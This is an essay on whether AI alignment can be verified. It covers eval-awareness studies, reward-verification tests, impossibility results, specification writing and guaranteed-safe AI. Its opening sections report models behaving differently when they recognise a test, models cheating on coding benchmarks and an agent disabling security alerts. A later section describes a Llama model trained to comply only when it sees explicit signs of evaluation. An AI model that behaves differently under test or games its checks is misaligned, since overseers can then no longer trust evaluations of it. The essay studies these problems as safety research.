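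Similar scores are hard to interpret if the newer model recognises more of the tests. thezvi takes them as a sign of regression, arguing that such tests become more misleading as models improve. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had early access to GPT-6 Astra, was more cautious about its own results. It wrote that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, as quoted by the news site Transformer.

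*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

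Success seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. When its written reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, the success rate was 61.3%. When it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because a genuine warning then looked like part of the attack. In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right aim raised its success rate substantially and telling it the wrong aim lowered it substantially. The study covered six models, and the test and real cases were only roughly matched, so the exact gaps are less certain than the pattern.

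Other results suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. When peralice added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Peralice's line hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's bare announcement did not.

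A test score can be wrong in either direction. A misaligned system may pass a test meant to catch it (a false pass), and a system that behaves well at work may fail. Subtracting a standard safety margin therefore cannot correct the score. Test scores can still help rank models. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. But a ranking does not show how often a particular system will fail, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to let it act.

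This problem concerns systems that can reason about their situation, such as agents built on language models. There is no reason to expect it from a fixed program like Rafy's gate.

### How far better accuracy tests help

Advocates of accuracy testing can fairly reply that these are faults of particular tests, and that testers know how to fix many of them. Weighting failures by severity exposes the ones that occur in emergencies. METR's maintainers provided a better accuracy test than the automated one, and Zhong and colleagues nearly eliminated successful cheating by hiding the tests from the models. Developers should make at least some of these improvements.

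Severity weights, however, apply only to cases that somebody has recognised as severe. A request to take 20 megawatts off a line looks routine. If the reference standard omits the hospital, cutting its feeder is scored as correct, and the weighting adds no penalty.

Test sets can address more of the problem if testers add emergencies, interview experts to draw out what they usually leave unsaid, and ask a panel to review a sample of the answers that passed. But the tests still cannot cover a limit that nobody thought of. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and switched off security alerts because it applied the instruction to them too. Few test designers would have thought to include that case.

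More realistic cases also do not reliably prevent a model from recognising a test. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with personal details removed, while another model simulates the responses of the software tools they use. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

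Hidden cases make it harder for a system to tailor its answers to the marking scheme, but they don't improve the scheme itself. The agent in METR's 2025 study never saw the tests, and METR still found none of its work ready to use. Hidden answers can also leak. METR had to exclude several of that study's runs because the agent had found the human solution online. When the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks, it counted 38 cases of cheating, and in almost all of them the model had reproduced published fixes from its training data. A grid test built from famous power cuts would have the same weakness, because the official reports on what went wrong and what the operators should have done are public.

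## Can a short test show that a system has the expert's objective?

An accuracy test covers only the cases in it. If testers could check the objective a system pursues, they could also learn something about how it would handle cases nobody thought to include. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider, Anca Dragan and Scott Niekum work out when such a check is possible. They compare the idea to a driving test, in which every candidate answers the same few questions.

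### What the test has to establish

Brown and colleagues represent the expert's wishes by a reward function. The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward it collects on average from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A policy π′ is ε-aligned if, in every state s:

V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

Under the expert's reward function, V\*(s) is the best value that any policy could achieve from s, and V^π′(s) is the value that the system's policy achieves. Alignment is exact when ε = 0.

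The condition applies in every state, so a thousand good routine decisions can't make up for one disastrous decision in an emergency, although they can in an accuracy score. The condition also allows harmless differences. For example, if the expert doesn't mind whether the factory or the cold store loses power, the system may choose either.

A test's designer sets limits on the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a misaligned system passes, and the false-fail rate, which is the chance that an aligned system fails. The designer then tries to use as few questions as possible within those limits. The chance that a system which has passed is misaligned also depends on the share of candidates that are misaligned. Suppose a test passes every aligned system and one misaligned system in ten. If 20 of 100 candidates are misaligned, 82 pass, and two of those (about 2%) are misaligned. If 80 are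 misaligned, 28 pass, and eight of those (about 29%) are misaligned.

### Why behaviour fits many objectives

Doubling every reward does not change a system's choices, so observation cannot reveal the difference, but this ambiguity is harmless. The all-zero reward function, which gives every situation a score of zero, is more troublesome because it makes all actions equally good and any behaviour optimal. A system with this objective could keep the hospital supplied throughout a test and cut it off the next day, and both behaviours would be optimal.

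Every policy that is optimal under the system's reward function must therefore also be optimal under the expert's. It is not enough for the expert's preferred policy to be optimal under the system's reward function.

To turn this into something a tester can check, Brown and colleagues assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as minutes of overload. Let Φ(s, a) list the discounted total of each feature that follows if the system takes action a in state s and an optimal policy for the expert takes over afterwards. A system with weights w′ passes if

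w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best there by the expert's reward function, and every action b that is not. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality. The all-zero weights fail because zero is not greater than zero. Many of the inequalities follow from others, and a standard technique called linear programming finds the ones the tester can drop.

A system that passes all the inequalities is guaranteed to be exactly aligned, but one that fails an inequality may still be aligned. Suppose the expert would accept cutting off either the factory or the cold store, but not the hospital. A system that ranks the factory as the best one to cut off, the hospital second and the cold store last fails one inequality. But it never makes a bad choice as long as cutting off the factory is always an option.

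### An example with two questions

Suppose the invented grid operator cares about only two things, overload minutes and lost supply, and counts each lost megawatt-hour as five overload minutes. The system charges itself u points for an overload minute and v points for a lost megawatt-hour, so its exchange rate is v/u. The tester asks for two preferences:

- **10 overload minutes or 3 lost megawatt-hours?** The operator prefers the overload, because 3 megawatt-hours count as 15 minutes. A system that agrees has 10u < 3v.
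- **3 lost megawatt-hours or 20 overload minutes?** The operator prefers the lost supply. A system that agrees has 3v < 20u.

The answers together imply 10u < 20u, so u is positive. This rules out the all-zero objective and any objective that rewards overloads. Dividing by 3u then gives an exchange rate between 3.3 and 6.7.

Whether that is narrow enough depends on the choices the system will face. The operator would give up 1 megawatt-hour to avoid 6 overload minutes. A system with an exchange rate of 6.5 minutes per megawatt-hour would accept the overload, a loss of one minute by the operator's measure. A system that passes can lose up to 1.7 overload minutes for each megawatt-hour by which its choice differs from the operator's. That is at most about 5 minutes if the choices differ by 3 megawatt-hours, but it could be about 500 minutes if they differ by 300. Losses from successive decisions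 add up, and ε has to cover the total.

Someone therefore has to choose ε and estimate how much energy is at stake to determine whether two questions are enough. If they are not, the tester can ask about closer choices. For example, comparing 3 megawatt-hours with 14 minutes and then with 16 narrows the exchange rate to between 4.7 and 5.3, and cuts the largest loss to a third of a minute per megawatt-hour.

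Neither pair of questions mentions the hospital. A system with an exchange rate of exactly five would pass both but would still open the hospital's feeder if doing so shed the least energy.

### What the tester can ask

The main theorem covers rational systems, which take only actions that are optimal under some reward function. The system's reward must also depend on the same features as the expert's. The number of questions needed depends on what the tester can find out. In this table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.

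| What the tester learns | Questions needed | Exact verification? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's weights | One | Yes |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k | Yes |
| The long-run value it assigns to states and actions | At most k × (d + 1) | Yes |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | Few, because random questions shrink the range of possible weights exponentially | Yes |
| Which actions it takes | No finite number is enough | No |

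The tester can find the k weights from the rewards in k suitable states by solving k equations. The tester can also use long-run values, because the immediate reward equals the value of an action minus the discounted value of what follows it. Preferences give inequalities instead, like those in the grid example.

Actions are different because a system may choose partly at random. Suppose it opens the right feeder 99% of the time. The chance that it does so 100 times in a row is 37%, and the chance of 500 in a row is 0.7%. The chance keeps falling as the test gets longer but never reaches zero, so some misaligned systems can pass a test of any length. Assuming that the system is rational does not help, since even random behaviour is rational if the reward is always zero.

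This result rules out certainty, but a tester who accepts a small false-pass rate can still learn a lot from the system's actions. The result also does not apply to a tester who can read the system's exact action probabilities in every state, which is feasible only when there are few states. A power grid has far too many because its loads vary continuously.

### Results in simulation

Brown and colleagues first tried their tests in gridworlds, small maps that an agent crosses one square at a time. On one map, reaching the goal earned the agent 50 points, crossing a white square lost it 1 point, and crossing a water square lost it 50. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot on this map. The first tested whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the second tested whether it would rather cross white squares than water.

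On randomly generated maps, tests based on weights or preferences made no errors. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly shows that the software worked. Tests based on actions sometimes passed misaligned agents. The most accurate of these checked the agent's action at each step of a few informative routes.

Another method used questions about "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average one. This resembles adding more emergencies to an accuracy test. It was inefficient because many states were critical for the same reason, so the number of questions grew with the map even when the objective stayed just as simple.

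The next experiment used a driving simulator, and a program with a known reward function stood in for the human. The program chose between two trajectories up to 100 times, and software reduced its choices to a short test. The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them had only six questions.

That 100% shows only that the six questions predicted the result of a much longer questionnaire. The researchers counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the stand-in on more than 1,000 questions of the same kind. They did not measure how much value its driving would lose, which is what ε-alignment depends on.

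In a pilot study with real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. The researchers judged whether each candidate was really aligned by looking at a trajectory it would drive and deciding whether the driving seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it doesn't examine situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches. They aimed for about half the candidates to be aligned, so guessing would score about 50%. The 72% was the best result across several values of ε, and a value fixed in advance might have done worse. This was the only experiment that used a real person's preferences, and it is too weak to show whether the method works with people.

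### Two questions for every environment

The tests described so far apply to one environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify ε-alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and the same expert reward function.

The tester rescales the expert's reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state, the system can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. If the expert scores a state at 0.6, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best state is as good as staying.

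In one environment, the tester sets every gamble slightly below this break-even point, so an aligned system should always stay. In the other, the tester sets every gamble slightly above it, so an aligned system should always take the gamble. If the system passes both tests, the tester knows the system's rescaled reward in every state to within ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, that margin is 0.005.

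Each "query", however, requires the system's entire policy, meaning the action it would choose in every state, so a grid model with a million states would require about two million choices. The tester must also be able to build any environment, including one where a single action takes the grid from a mild overload to either perfect health or total blackout. The proof divides by the difference between the system's best and worst rewards, which is zero when every reward is zero, so it does not cover that case. No control room could run this test, but the theorem does show that checking an objective can take fewer queries than learning one from scratch.

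### Do the assumptions hold?

A rational system never makes a planning mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that for systems that make such mistakes, behaviour alone cannot rule out any objective. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. For example, an operator who cuts off a hospital's supply may have intended to do so, or may have wanted to maintain the supply but planned badly.

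Scientists usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because reversing both the reward function and the planner gives the same behaviour and takes only a slightly longer description. This part of their argument is less rigorous than the rest, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

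The paper is about human preferences, so the problem it describes arises twice in alignment testing, once when someone infers the expert's objective from past decisions and again when someone infers the system's. Its remedy is to add assumptions that observation cannot supply, for example that grid operators are not trying to black out hospitals. That assumption seems reasonable for operators, but it is harder to justify for a new AI system, because the test is supposed to establish whether the system has such an aim.

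An objective verified on one set of equipment may not carry over when the equipment changes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of evidence unchanged. They prove that evidence from one environment can leave the reward function almost unconstrained in another where actions have different effects.

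Suppose a switching operation goes smoothly 90% of the time and causes a local outage 10% of the time. One system scores a smooth switch at 0 and an outage at −10, which averages −1. Another scores a smooth switch at −2 and an outage at +8, which also averages −1, so the two behave identically. Then a change to the network makes outages as likely as smooth switches. The averages become −5 and +3, and the second system favours the operation.

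This ambiguity arises only if the reward can depend on what happens after the action. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining different kinds of evidence can reduce ambiguity, and they suggest that evidence from several environments would help. A tester could therefore ask about the same trade-off on several versions of the grid.

Brown and colleagues regard shared features as their biggest assumption, and the hospital shows what happens when a feature is missing. They argue that features can be as complex as necessary, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants and ask for a new one. That works if the person's behaviour reveals the gap, but a robot can't detect it from an operator who has never had to choose between the hospital and another customer.

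Asking a system how much weight it gives each factor takes only one question, but the test works only if the answer is accurate. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained each model to choose as 100 imaginary characters would in decisions such as buying a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, and the models saw only example choices. The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and asked the models to report those weights.

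The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on examples of accurate reports raised both to about 0.75. The reports of untrained versions were almost unrelated to the weights, so the models had not simply guessed from common sense. This is a notable ability, but even 0.75 leaves large errors on individual weights, and the result of the grid test might depend on one of them. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

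Testers can infer the weights from many of the system's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did, instead of relying on self-reports. But a system that detects a test may choose differently in real use.

The test also assumes that the expert has a fixed reward function. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons across three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when more factors conflicted. Transplant doctors might be more consistent than these survey participants.

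This inconsistency limits how precise a short test can be. The questions that narrow the exchange rate most are those close to the expert's point of indifference, such as 3 megawatt-hours against 14 or 16 minutes, but Keswani and colleagues found that people were least consistent on these comparisons. Beyond some level of precision, the result would reflect day-to-day variation in the expert's answers.

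Even if an expert's objective is stable, the expert has to communicate it to the system. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), each person made 13 risky choices and also wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose on their behalf. An agent given only two of the person's choices predicted what the person would choose as well as an agent given the prompt. People may therefore find it easier to convey an objective through examples than through instructions, although the result also reflects how little they managed to put into their prompts.

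*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a language model's outputs to estimate how plausible each of many reward functions is, rather than assuming that a tester can identify one correct function. It then checks how far those estimates can be trusted and tests whether the inferred reward is useful for guiding a policy. In the grid example, the result might be a 90% probability that the exchange rate lies between 4 and 6. This range shows uncertainty that a single number would leave out, but it still depends on the chosen features and on an assumed model of how preferences produce choices.

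Together, the assumptions are closest to true for conventional optimisation software, such as a program that schedules generators by minimising a written cost formula. A tester can read the formula's weights, and the main risk is that the formula omits something. An agent built on a language model has no such formula, may plan badly and may respond to features that nobody listed.

### What the impossibility results prove

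*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers a tester who observes a system in a finite number of situations, where the system can react to signs that it is being tested. If two objectives produce the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere, the tester cannot determine from these observations which objective the system has.

The conclusion follows almost directly from those assumptions, so its relevance depends on whether real systems fit them. To show that such systems are possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama language model that complied fully when its prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but diverged when the signs were only implicit. This does not show that such systems are common.

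The result does not contradict Brown and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the system's reward and the expert's are based on the same features. That assumption does not hold when the system's reward depends on whether it is being tested and the expert's does not.

Santos-Grueiro also shows that the harder it is to tell from a system's surroundings whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If the available clues let a system guess correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, the probability of any action can differ by at most about 14 percentage points. That is still a large gap for a hospital's power supply, so making tests a little more realistic is not enough.

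Other impossibility results concern computation. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every possible AI model whether its outputs meet a non-trivial standard of alignment. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) finds that the question is undecidable for systems that can run any computation, meaning that no procedure always gives a correct answer. For simpler feedforward networks, where information flows only from input to output, the question is decidable but NP-hard, so the computing time may become impractical as networks grow. Großmann notes that Agarwal also shows that finite observations cannot generally certify such a property when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

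The difficulty remains even when the hardware is restricted. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* extends the argument to finite settings, where part of the obstacle is the computing resources needed rather than undecidability.

These are also worst-case results, so it may still be possible to check a restricted system. Brown and colleagues get a short test by assuming that a few weights determine everything the system does. Melo and colleagues would instead build systems only from operations already proved to be aligned. They argue that a system's design should guarantee alignment, because checking an arbitrary finished model may be impossible.

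## Can the expert's intent be written down and the system proved to meet it?

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those no tester thought to try. But a proof only shows that a system meets its specification, so somebody still has to establish that the specification matches what the expert meant, which engineers call validation. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls the translation of informal wishes into checkable statements "intent formalization." *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that this translation will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or just produces more of it.

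One of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both readings are reasonable, and a language model typically writes the first program. If the user wanted the second, a proof that the program keeps one copy of each number would be correct but wouldn't help. The user can specify the second reading with two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original list appears in the result.

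Specifications range from a single worked example to a description so complete that software can generate the program from it. Lahiri gives an example of the complete kind in 3DGen, an AI system that translated published internet standards into formal descriptions and produced verified code for reading 20 network data formats. But 3DGen started from standards in which engineers had already written out at length what they wanted, while the invented grid operator typed only one line.

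### Specifications that reject too much or too little

A specification can reject behaviour the expert would accept, or accept behaviour the expert would reject. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. Some computer scientists use the two words the other way round. Leaving the hospital off the list of protected loads makes the grid specification incomplete, because it accepts an action the operator would reject.

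Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both properties without needing the program itself. The method starts from test inputs and their correct outputs. A specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every correct pair. Software then alters each correct output, for example by dropping a number from a list, and the completeness score is:

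completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ all altered outputs

A specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound and has a completeness score of zero.

In one case, GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

- if x is in the result, then x is in both lists;
- no element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", the best of three grades. But the first condition works in only one direction. It keeps wrong elements out of the result without requiring the right ones to be there, so an empty list always satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" repairs it. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, whose common elements are 4 and 5, the two versions compare as follows:

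| Program's answer | Specification labelled strong | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 6 | Rejects | Rejects |

The original specification's completeness score was 0.6. Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and for most of them its scores matched the reviewers' labels. It found at least two more that the reviewers had overrated. One, for a program that should find the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the answer. For the list 1, 5, 9, it would accept 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 8. The tool also exposed mistakes in the tests, where 25 had been entered as the cube of 5.

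A grid specification can have the same flaw as the specification for common elements. If its only rule is that every feeder the system opens must be unprotected, a system that opens no feeders satisfies it even while the transmission line overheats.

Lahiri's score is harder to use in a control room because it treats any altered output as wrong. If the correct action is to cut off the factory, software might alter it to cutting off the cold store, which the operator would also accept, or the hospital, which the operator would reject. Only a person who knows the area can say which alterations are mistakes. Lahiri writes more generally that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Showing an operator the altered actions could still be useful, since an operator who forgot to mention the hospital would probably object on seeing its feeder in the list.

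### Asking the user about examples

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, puts such examples to the user. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder shows the user a test, asks whether the output is right, and discards every program that conflicts with the answer. It prefers tests on which the candidates disagree, and ranks each test by this score:

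score = (size of the smaller group) ÷ (size of the larger group)

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. If two of five candidate plans cut off the hospital and three cut off the factory, a question about the hospital scores 2/3. If all five cut off the hospital, the question scores zero, even though that is when the operator most needs to be asked.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the approach on 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each programmer did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. For every task, the AI had written five programs, only one of them correct, and the programmer had to decide which, if any, was correct. The average success rate was 40% with an ordinary assistant that displayed all five programs. It was 84% with a version of TiCoder that asked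 whether a proposed output was right, a statistically significant improvement. With a version that asked users to supply the correct output, it was 64%, which was not significantly different from 40%.

One question suggests why supplying answers was harder. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 correctly approved it. When the researchers hid the answer, half the participants incorrectly said 3. People may recognise a correct answer more easily than they produce one, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A mistaken reply eliminates every correct program and leaves only wrong ones.

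The gain from 40% to 84% is large, but each percentage rests on one task per participant. The researchers also made sure participants understood what each program was supposed to do, so the study shows that people can use examples to communicate an intent they already have clearly in mind. It did not test whether examples remind people of something they forgot. In a larger simulation on two sets of programming exercises, the share of correct programs rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but a reference solution answered the questions in place of the user and never gave a wrong reply.

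Another approach is to show the user the specification itself. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a tool for checking code in Ansible, a language administrators use to configure computers. The user describes a task in ordinary English, then confirms a formal version written to read almost like English. Astrogator checks the AI-written code against the confirmed version. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

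Those rates describe the checking of code, and the user still has to confirm the formal version. Councilman and colleagues describe the remaining gap using sets. Let U be the programs the user would accept and S the programs that satisfy the specification. If the specification faithfully translates what the user wrote, S should contain all of U, but it usually contains other programs too, because the user left things out. A request to create a file may not mention who should own it. A program in S but outside U passes verification and is still wrong, like the plan to cut off the hospital.

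### Letting AI write the specification

Experts have little time to write formal conditions, so researchers have asked language models to do it. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested this on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. They gave GPT-4 and StarChat, an openly available model, the programmers' comments on each faulty function and asked for conditions that the function's output should meet. A condition counted as catching a bug if the faulty version violated it and the repaired version met it in all the tests.

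The models' conditions caught 64 of 525 bugs (12%). This total combines two models and two kinds of prompt, with ten conditions per function for each combination. The best single combination caught 47 bugs (9%). For one of the 64 bugs, the comments said that no line of text should exceed a given width. GPT-4 turned this into a condition, and the program violated it.

Endres and colleagues could identify the useful conditions because they had the repaired programs, which someone looking for an unknown bug doesn't have. With the best combination, a single condition had a 39% chance of being correct, so a programmer would have to sort real alarms from many false ones. These models date from 2023, and newer ones should write better conditions. But a model that works from comments can recover only what the comments contain or what it can infer from general knowledge. For example, it might well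 infer that hospitals need electricity, but not that feeder 14 supplies a hospital.

### Two independent formalizations

If nobody is available to check a specification, a program can generate many versions with a model and choose the most common one. This fails when the model often makes the same mistake. In one exercise, the task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, a model wrote the correct specification five times. Eight times it wrote one that allowed the answer −1 for every list, so the wrong specification was chosen.

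In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make such coincidences rarer. For each task, software breaks the model's first attempts into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Both languages can express all of those attempts, but their formulas are structured differently, so the model cannot turn one into the other just by swapping words. The model then writes the specification separately in each language. The method accepts a specification only if another program proves that a version in one language is equivalent to a version in the other.

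Dai and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming problems with a small OpenAI model and a fast model from the Qwen family, run with and without extended reasoning. Between 44% and 81% of the specifications the method accepted were correct, depending on the model, the problems and how strictly the researchers treated checks that ran out of time. For majority voting, the range was 26% to 70%. The method did better partly because it accepted specifications for fewer tasks, 30% in the easier set and 9% in the harder one, compared with 73% and 49% for voting.

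Many of the errors made the specifications too strict. The accepted specifications that allowed all the correct answers tested also rejected 98.6% of buggy programs in the easier set and 96.2% in the harder one, averaged over the three model settings. An overly strict specification mostly causes false alarms in ordinary software, but in a grid emergency it could block the disconnection that prevents a wider blackout.

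The method misses errors that both versions share, because the versions are still equivalent. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9% of the time on the easier problems and 5.7% on the harder ones. For pairs written in a single ordinary language, the rates were 25.2% and 10.1%. Using two languages therefore reduces shared errors but leaves many. One reason is that the versions in both languages come from the same first attempts. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of those attempts had been right.

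An error in the instruction also affects both versions. If the operator never mentions the hospital, the model can omit it from both, and the proof that they are equivalent will still succeed. Using a different model for each version might remove some misreadings, but it would not supply the missing fact. The independence has to start earlier, for example with two experts who separately write down what must not happen.

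Disagreement between the versions can still be informative. One task asked whether any rotation of one word occurs inside another, without saying what to do if the word to be rotated is empty. In one language, eight of ten versions required the answer "no" in that case, while in the other all ten required "yes". Among the model's ordinary attempts, 13 had answered "yes" and only two "no", so a vote would have hidden the ambiguity. Comparing the versions in the two languages revealed it, so someone could ask the user which answer was intended.

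### When the physical world breaks the premises

A program also depends on the software and hardware beneath it. Engineers can prove all these layers correct together. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains why people then have to trust only the top specification, which states what the user wants, and the bottom one, which states what the lowest layer will do. If two adjacent layers rely on conflicting assumptions, the combined proof fails unless the conflict makes no difference to the final result. In one of the article's examples, a single proof covers all the digital parts of an internet-connected lightbulb. Whether the bulb lights up also depends on the wiring and the power supply.

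In June 1996, a mistake of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and stored a value related to horizontal speed in a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. Engineers had not protected this step against larger values because Ariane 4's flight path kept the value well below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so the value exceeded the limit and the guidance unit shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit ran the same software and had just failed in the same way. Even a correct proof that the software worked for every Ariane 4 flight path would not have saved the rocket.

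### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make such premises explicit. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
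- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Rafy's grid gate is a small example of the same idea, with a simulation as its world model and a list of limits as its specification. The AI system that proposes the actions can be unreliable or impossible to interpret, as long as the verifier checks every output. This is an advantage over tests that some language models recognise, because a system cannot pass the verifier's checks by behaving well only when it is being tested.

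Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The lowest level has no explicit model, only the assumptions contained in the training data. Higher levels use models learned from data, then models fully audited by human experts, then models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Safety specifications have a similar scale, from none to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Engineers already write useful specifications for limited purposes, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things.

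World models can also allow for uncertainty. A cautious model of the invented grid would include every plausible level of solar output, and the verifier would approve an action only if it was safe at all of them. But a wider range of possibilities leaves fewer actions the verifier can approve.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

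(1 − ε)^n

Suppose a grid system acts every ten minutes and ε is one in a thousand. The guaranteed probability is then 87% for one day (144 steps) and 36% for one week (1,008 steps). The system may be much safer than that, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show this. Estimating ε also requires evidence from the real grid.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

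In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that proofs of this kind can give strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's article that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. He added that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This last point is also an answer to many of the impossibility results about AI alignment.

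The first point matters less in a control room. Another commenter objected that engineers usually rely on measurements and local approximations, and build in large margins for effects their models miss. Grid operators need to know what a line can carry today, which they don't derive from particle physics. Rafy's gate let unsafe commands through when the recorded ratings were too high. Dickson's objection about data is therefore more serious for power grids, though better sensors and wider safety margins can reduce the problem.

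Another objection in the comments is that side effects are hard to rule out by proof. A program can be proved never to run two motors in opposite directions at once, but to prove that it will never harm anything else, somebody would first have to describe every way the rest of the world could be harmed. In Texas in 2021, for example, even a perfectly accurate model of the electrical network alone would have missed how the disconnections affected gas supplies.

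Omohundro responded by narrowing the goal from proving that a brain-like AI system will always act safely to protecting infrastructure against specified kinds of attack, for example by proving that hardware does not leak secret keys. The narrower goal is more realistic, but it leaves out much of what an expert means by a good outcome.

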